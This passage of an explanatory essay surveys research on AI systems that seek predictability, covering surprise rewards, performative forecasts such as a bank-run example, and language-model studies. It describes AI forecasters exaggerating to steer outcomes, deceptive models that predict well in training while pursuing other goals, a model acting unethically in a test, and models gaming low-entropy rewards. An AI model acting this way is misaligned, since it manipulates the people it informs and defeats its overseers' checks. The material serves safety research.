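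Many of the violations came from ambiguous requests. For example, a user asks the model to forward a colleague's email, but two emails have the same subject, and the model sends one without asking which. On tasks like this, models acted before asking in 38.8% of runs, although they had instructions to ask first.

Checking whether each change was authorized avoids some of the problems with baselines. The test doesn't hold a model responsible for changes that other people make, so it gives the model no reason to stop them. It would also catch some of what a surprise minimizer might do. If a user asks an agent to cancel one meeting and it cancels the whole series, the calendar becomes more predictable, but the extra cancellations count as violations. But the test doesn't measure how much harm a violation does, and someone has to list the permitted changes for every task. That is manageable for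 an agent that runs a calendar, but much harder for one with wide power over a town.

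## Whether any AI system is a strong surprise minimizer

No known AI system is a strong surprise minimizer. Berseth et al. and Rhinehart et al. trained agents with a suitable objective, but those agents act in small simulated worlds. Much more capable systems exist, but their designers gave them other objectives. Such a system could still acquire a drive for predictability from one term in a larger reward, from making forecasts that influence events, or as a side effect of learning to predict text.

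### Surprise as part of a larger reward

When Berseth and colleagues added a reward for low surprise to ordinary tasks, they expected it to help where avoiding unpredictable situations is also good for the task. They weighted it to be similar in size to the task reward. In a Doom game where the agent already earned reward for surviving, the added reward sped up learning and reduced deaths. Its advantage over other methods was clearer in harder versions of the Doom games.

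In *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control*, Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues (2021) applied the same idea to people, though only simulated ones. Their controller sets hourly electricity prices for office workers. Each day it receives the utility's prices and sets its own, and the workers move some of their energy use to cheaper hours. The controller earns more when the office's energy bill is lower. It also earns a surprise reward, based on the average μ and spread σ of past energy use in each hour:

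−sum over i of [log σ_i + (s_i − μ_i)² / (2σ_i²)]

Here s_i is that day's use in hour i. The squared part penalizes unusual days, and the log σ part penalizes a wide spread.

With a weight of 0.12 on the surprise reward, energy use became steadier from day to day. The controller also settled on good prices after about 50,000 steps, compared with 110,000 without the surprise reward, and the final energy reward was the same. A weight of 0.01 made no noticeable difference, while weights of 0.25 and above did worse than no surprise reward.

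The controller got this steadiness by making the workers shift their energy use to the hours just before the expensive period, which would create a new peak if many buildings did the same. Arnold and colleagues blame this on costs that the simulation left out, and argue that a better task reward would fix it.

A task reward limits the drive for predictability when reducing surprise would lose the agent more reward than it gains. Suppose the robot in the yard earns 10 points a day for mowing and loses 0.12 points for each bit of surprise. Over a year, fencing the woman out saves a net 595 bits, worth about 71 points. If building the fence takes ten days away from mowing, the robot loses 100 points, so it doesn't build the fence. Over two years, however, the fence saves 1,690 bits, worth about 203 points, so the robot builds it. A lasting loss works better as a limit. If the woman is a customer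 and the fence loses the robot 1 point every day, the 0.36 points a day it gains from lower surprise never make up for this.

The task reward does not discourage suppressing a disturbance when doing so both increases that reward and reduces surprise. If the energy controller could empty the office, doing so would improve both, since an empty office uses little energy and is very predictable.

A small weight on the surprise reward can also understate its influence. In the formula above, halving the spread for one hour of the day raises the average surprise reward by 0.69. Halving it for ten hours raises the weighted reward by about 0.83. Because the energy reward depends on the logarithm of the bill, this increase equals the reward for cutting the bill by more than half. Each further halving of the spread adds the same amount, however steady energy use already is, but there is a limit to how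 far the bill can fall. A more capable controller might therefore get a growing share of its reward from steadiness. A designer could prevent this by setting a minimum for σ. The problem doesn't arise in a game like Tetris, where log p(s) can't rise above zero.

### The incentive to make a forecast easy

A system that only makes forecasts may be less safe than it seems, because some forecasts change what happens. If a newspaper predicts that a bank will fail, its readers may withdraw their money. Researchers call such predictions performative.

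Suppose an event has several possible outcomes with probabilities q_i, and a forecaster announces the probabilities p_i. Under the logarithmic score, the forecaster earns log p_i when outcome i occurs. Its average score is

sum over i of q_i log p_i = −H(q) − D(q, p)

Here D is the penalty for a mistaken model, as with the biased coin, so a forecaster that can't influence the event does best by reporting the true probabilities. Scoring rules with this property are called proper.

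An honest forecast then scores −H(q) on average, so more predictable events give higher scores. The average is −1 bit for a 50/50 event, about −0.47 for a 90/10 event and 0 for a certain one. A forecaster that could turn a 50/50 event into a certainty would therefore gain 1 bit. The usual theory assumes that forecasters can't do this. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) finds the assumption stated explicitly in a 1956 paper by McCarthy, and *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) traces the worry about AI forecasters doing this to work by Armstrong and O'Rorke in 2017.

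Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example in which a newspaper's AI forecasts a bank run. If it announces a probability p, the probability of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate, because announcing any of them makes it the true probability of a run. Under the logarithmic score, 60% averages −0.97 bits, while 10% and 90% both average −0.47. An AI that cared only about its score would therefore be indifferent between a bank that probably survives and one that probably fails. It would get its best possible average, −0.36, by exaggerating. Announcing 97% raises the probability of a run to about 94%, so the highest-scoring forecast is both inaccurate and bad for the bank.

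Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations in which the only honest forecast doesn't get the highest score. When there are two outcomes, a designer can choose a rule that keeps the highest-scoring forecast as close to honest as desired, but the stakes then have to vary enormously across probabilities. Such a rule can still favour one honest forecast over another. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee forecasts arbitrarily close to honest.

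*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a simple class of scoring rules that removes the incentive to manipulate outcomes in a model with two possible outcomes. *Joint Scoring Rules* proposes zero-sum competition between several predictors, which could help because an event that is easy for everyone to predict gives none of them an advantage.

### Whether training lets a predictor use its influence

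These results concern a forecaster that accounts for its own influence and picks the forecast with the highest score. Many training methods don't produce one. If developers retrain the newspaper's AI after each forecast to match how often runs then occurred, each update treats that frequency as fixed and doesn't reward the AI for having changed it. The AI's forecasts move towards 10% if the first is below 60%, and towards 90% if the first is above 60%. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that such systems could be safer, because their forecasts are honest and they don't choose among honest forecasts to serve a goal.

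*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests when learning programs exploit their influence over the data they will later have to predict. In the simplest test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, and its loss is the squared error. Predicting zero for both is best on any single step. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly zero on the next step. A prediction just over 0.5 therefore adds about 0.25 to the average squared error on the current step, but lets the program predict the first number perfectly on the next.

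Programs that learned by ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts each prediction to reduce its own error, almost never distorted their predictions to make later tasks easier. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned to distort their predictions, although the measure of performance hadn't changed. Learners whose past distortions had made their current task easier scored well, so the method copied them.

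This can also happen without selection among learners. In a second test, based on the prisoner's dilemma, a program played against its own previous move and was meant to maximize only its present reward. One standard learning method kept cooperating with its future self in three of five runs. Its current and previous moves tended to be the same, so it associated cooperating with the reward that its earlier cooperation had earned.

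Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news service. A recommender predicts which articles users will click on, and putting an article at the top increases users' interest in its topic. Users who like the top article visit more often, while others gradually leave. After a few hundred steps, the audience had usually shrunk to a single type of user. With population-based training, predictions improved sooner, and both the audience and its interests changed faster. Among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, those trained this way changed their users more than equally accurate ordinary ones did.

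This is some of the clearest evidence that selecting predictors for accuracy can lead them to make people easier to predict. It doesn't show how much real news services do this, because the researchers built the drift into their simulation. They also moved learners between copies of the environment so that no learner would benefit from its own distortions. The swapping largely worked in the two simple tests but not in the simulated news service.

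### Language models and fixed text

A language model first learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. Its loss is the negative of the logarithmic score, which is its surprise at the text. The text is already written, so the model's predictions can't change it. If a sentence could continue in two equally likely ways, the model can't get its average loss at that point below 1 bit. Training on fixed text therefore never rewards the model for making the world more predictable.

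Training on old text doesn't teach the model to ignore its influence either. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, point out that such text contains no cases in which the model's prediction should have affected the outcome but didn't. The model's behavior once its outputs start to affect outcomes therefore depends on how it generalizes. They worry that a model might look for predictions that bring about highly stable worlds, since it can predict those best, and note that "live humans are harder to predict than dead ones". A model that relied on people to carry out its forecasts would have a reason to look for predictable futures that also looked good to them.

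The text that a language model is trained to predict may not stay fixed. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, compare language models to active-inference agents that can act but can hardly perceive the results. They describe three ways this could change. A model's published outputs could end up in its successor's training data, developers could fine-tune it on its conversations with users, or it could learn continuously while in use. Kulveit and colleagues predict that tighter feedback would lead models to change the world to match their predictions.

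That prediction may be too strong. As the bank example shows, a system can learn from the results of its own forecasts without being rewarded for influencing them. The risk would be greater if developers trained many versions, let each one influence the data it was later tested on, and kept the most accurate. Choosing between versions by their accuracy on the same pre-existing text wouldn't have this effect.

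### Being trained by prediction error and wanting less of it

Training a model to reduce its prediction error doesn't necessarily give it the goal of keeping that error low. The training program calculates the error and adjusts the model's internal numbers. The finished model could make excellent predictions without having accuracy as a goal, or any goals.

Hubinger and colleagues list several things that a capable language model could be, which would be hard to tell apart on ordinary training text.

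- An agent that minimizes its training loss would choose each output to match what it thought the training data would contain.
- An agent that maximizes its long-run predictive accuracy might give a poor answer now to make later predictions easier. Of the possibilities on the list, this is the closest to a strong surprise minimizer.
- A deceptive agent would predict well during training in order to pursue some other goal later.
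- A predictive model of the world would output whatever it judged most likely to come next, without trying to make its job easier.

They also list a general inductor, which considers every process that might be producing its data, and simpler possibilities such as a loose collection of heuristics. They expect the simpler possibilities to become less likely as models improve. They are relatively hopeful about getting a plain predictive model, because prediction is a simple goal to learn, but they are not certain.

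According to a more radical view that appeared in 2026, language models have no underlying reward or utility function and work by prediction alone. On this view, when a model acts through software tools, its outputs are predictions that it makes come true. "I will pick up the glass" counts as an action because expecting it brings it about, and a goal is an expected outcome that depends on the model's actions. Later training adds fairly stable expectations about the model's own character, and the model acts to keep the world consistent with all these expectations.

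One piece of evidence for this view is that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes behaves unethically in a test even after recognizing that the situation is artificial. This is less puzzling if the model is continuing the story that best fits the setting than if it is pursuing a fixed goal, which one might expect to guide it in every setting. But a model that had simply learned to give testers what they seemed to want could behave the same way.

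Even if this view is right, a language model would not necessarily act to make the world still. A model that predicts a busy market would act to keep it busy. The danger would depend on the model's predictions, just as it depends on an active-inference agent's prior preferences, and most human writing describes people who move about and change their minds.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for signs that language models process their own outputs differently from other text. They measured the entropy of each model's next-token predictions. In models that had been through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, entropy was three to four times lower on the model's own responses than on other text.

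Some models' responses might be easier to predict than others', so the researchers had five models read one another's answers to the same 20 prompts. Each model was most certain when reading its own answers. A model that had completed only the first stage of training was no more certain when reading its own. The effect was nearly absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion.

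G. and Lindsey also found an internal signal that tracks how surprising the latest token was. Artificially raising this signal in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters made its next prediction less certain, and lowering it made the prediction more certain. In another experiment, they asked the model to choose a food to discuss, but wrote the opening words of its answer themselves, about a food they had picked. The model was less certain about the rest of that answer than when they had asked about that food directly.

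At least one language model represents surprise internally, and post-trained models seem to determine early what they will write. A surprise minimizer might need both abilities, but neither shows that a model has the goal of keeping surprise low. Training that favours certain answers could make a model more confident in its own writing without giving it that goal. The researchers used simple prompts and models much less capable than the best available, and didn't study agents that act through tools.

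Some developers have explicitly rewarded models for low entropy. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), this was the only reward, and models from several families got better at mathematics and science questions. The method works when a model's confident answers are more often right. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a 2026 survey, it can eventually lead to overconfidence and worse reasoning.

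*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) describes a more extreme failure, in which a small model produced the same character for every prompt after a few updates with a low-entropy reward. When another model was rewarded with the raw log probability of its output, its answers quickly became much shorter and less accurate. That reward is a sum over tokens, and each extra token can only lower it, so the model does best by stopping early. An agent that adds up negative rewards might prefer to be shut down for the same reason.

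These models are surprise minimizers in a narrow sense, since their reward depends on how predictable their own text is. Like the household agents in Wang's experiment, they found a dark room, in their case by writing monotonous text. They could control only their text, so we can't tell whether an agent with tools and a similar reward would also try to suppress disturbances in its environment.

No published experiment appears to test directly whether a language-model agent changes its surroundings to reduce its own prediction error. Researchers could give an agent a task, a stream of random messages that doesn't affect its performance, and a switch that turns the messages off. If the agent regularly used the switch, they would still have to rule out that it was imitating people, who also silence distracting messages. They could also let the agent get used to the messages and then stop them.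 An agent that keeps the world consistent with its expectations might turn them back on, while one that minimizes entropy should leave them off.
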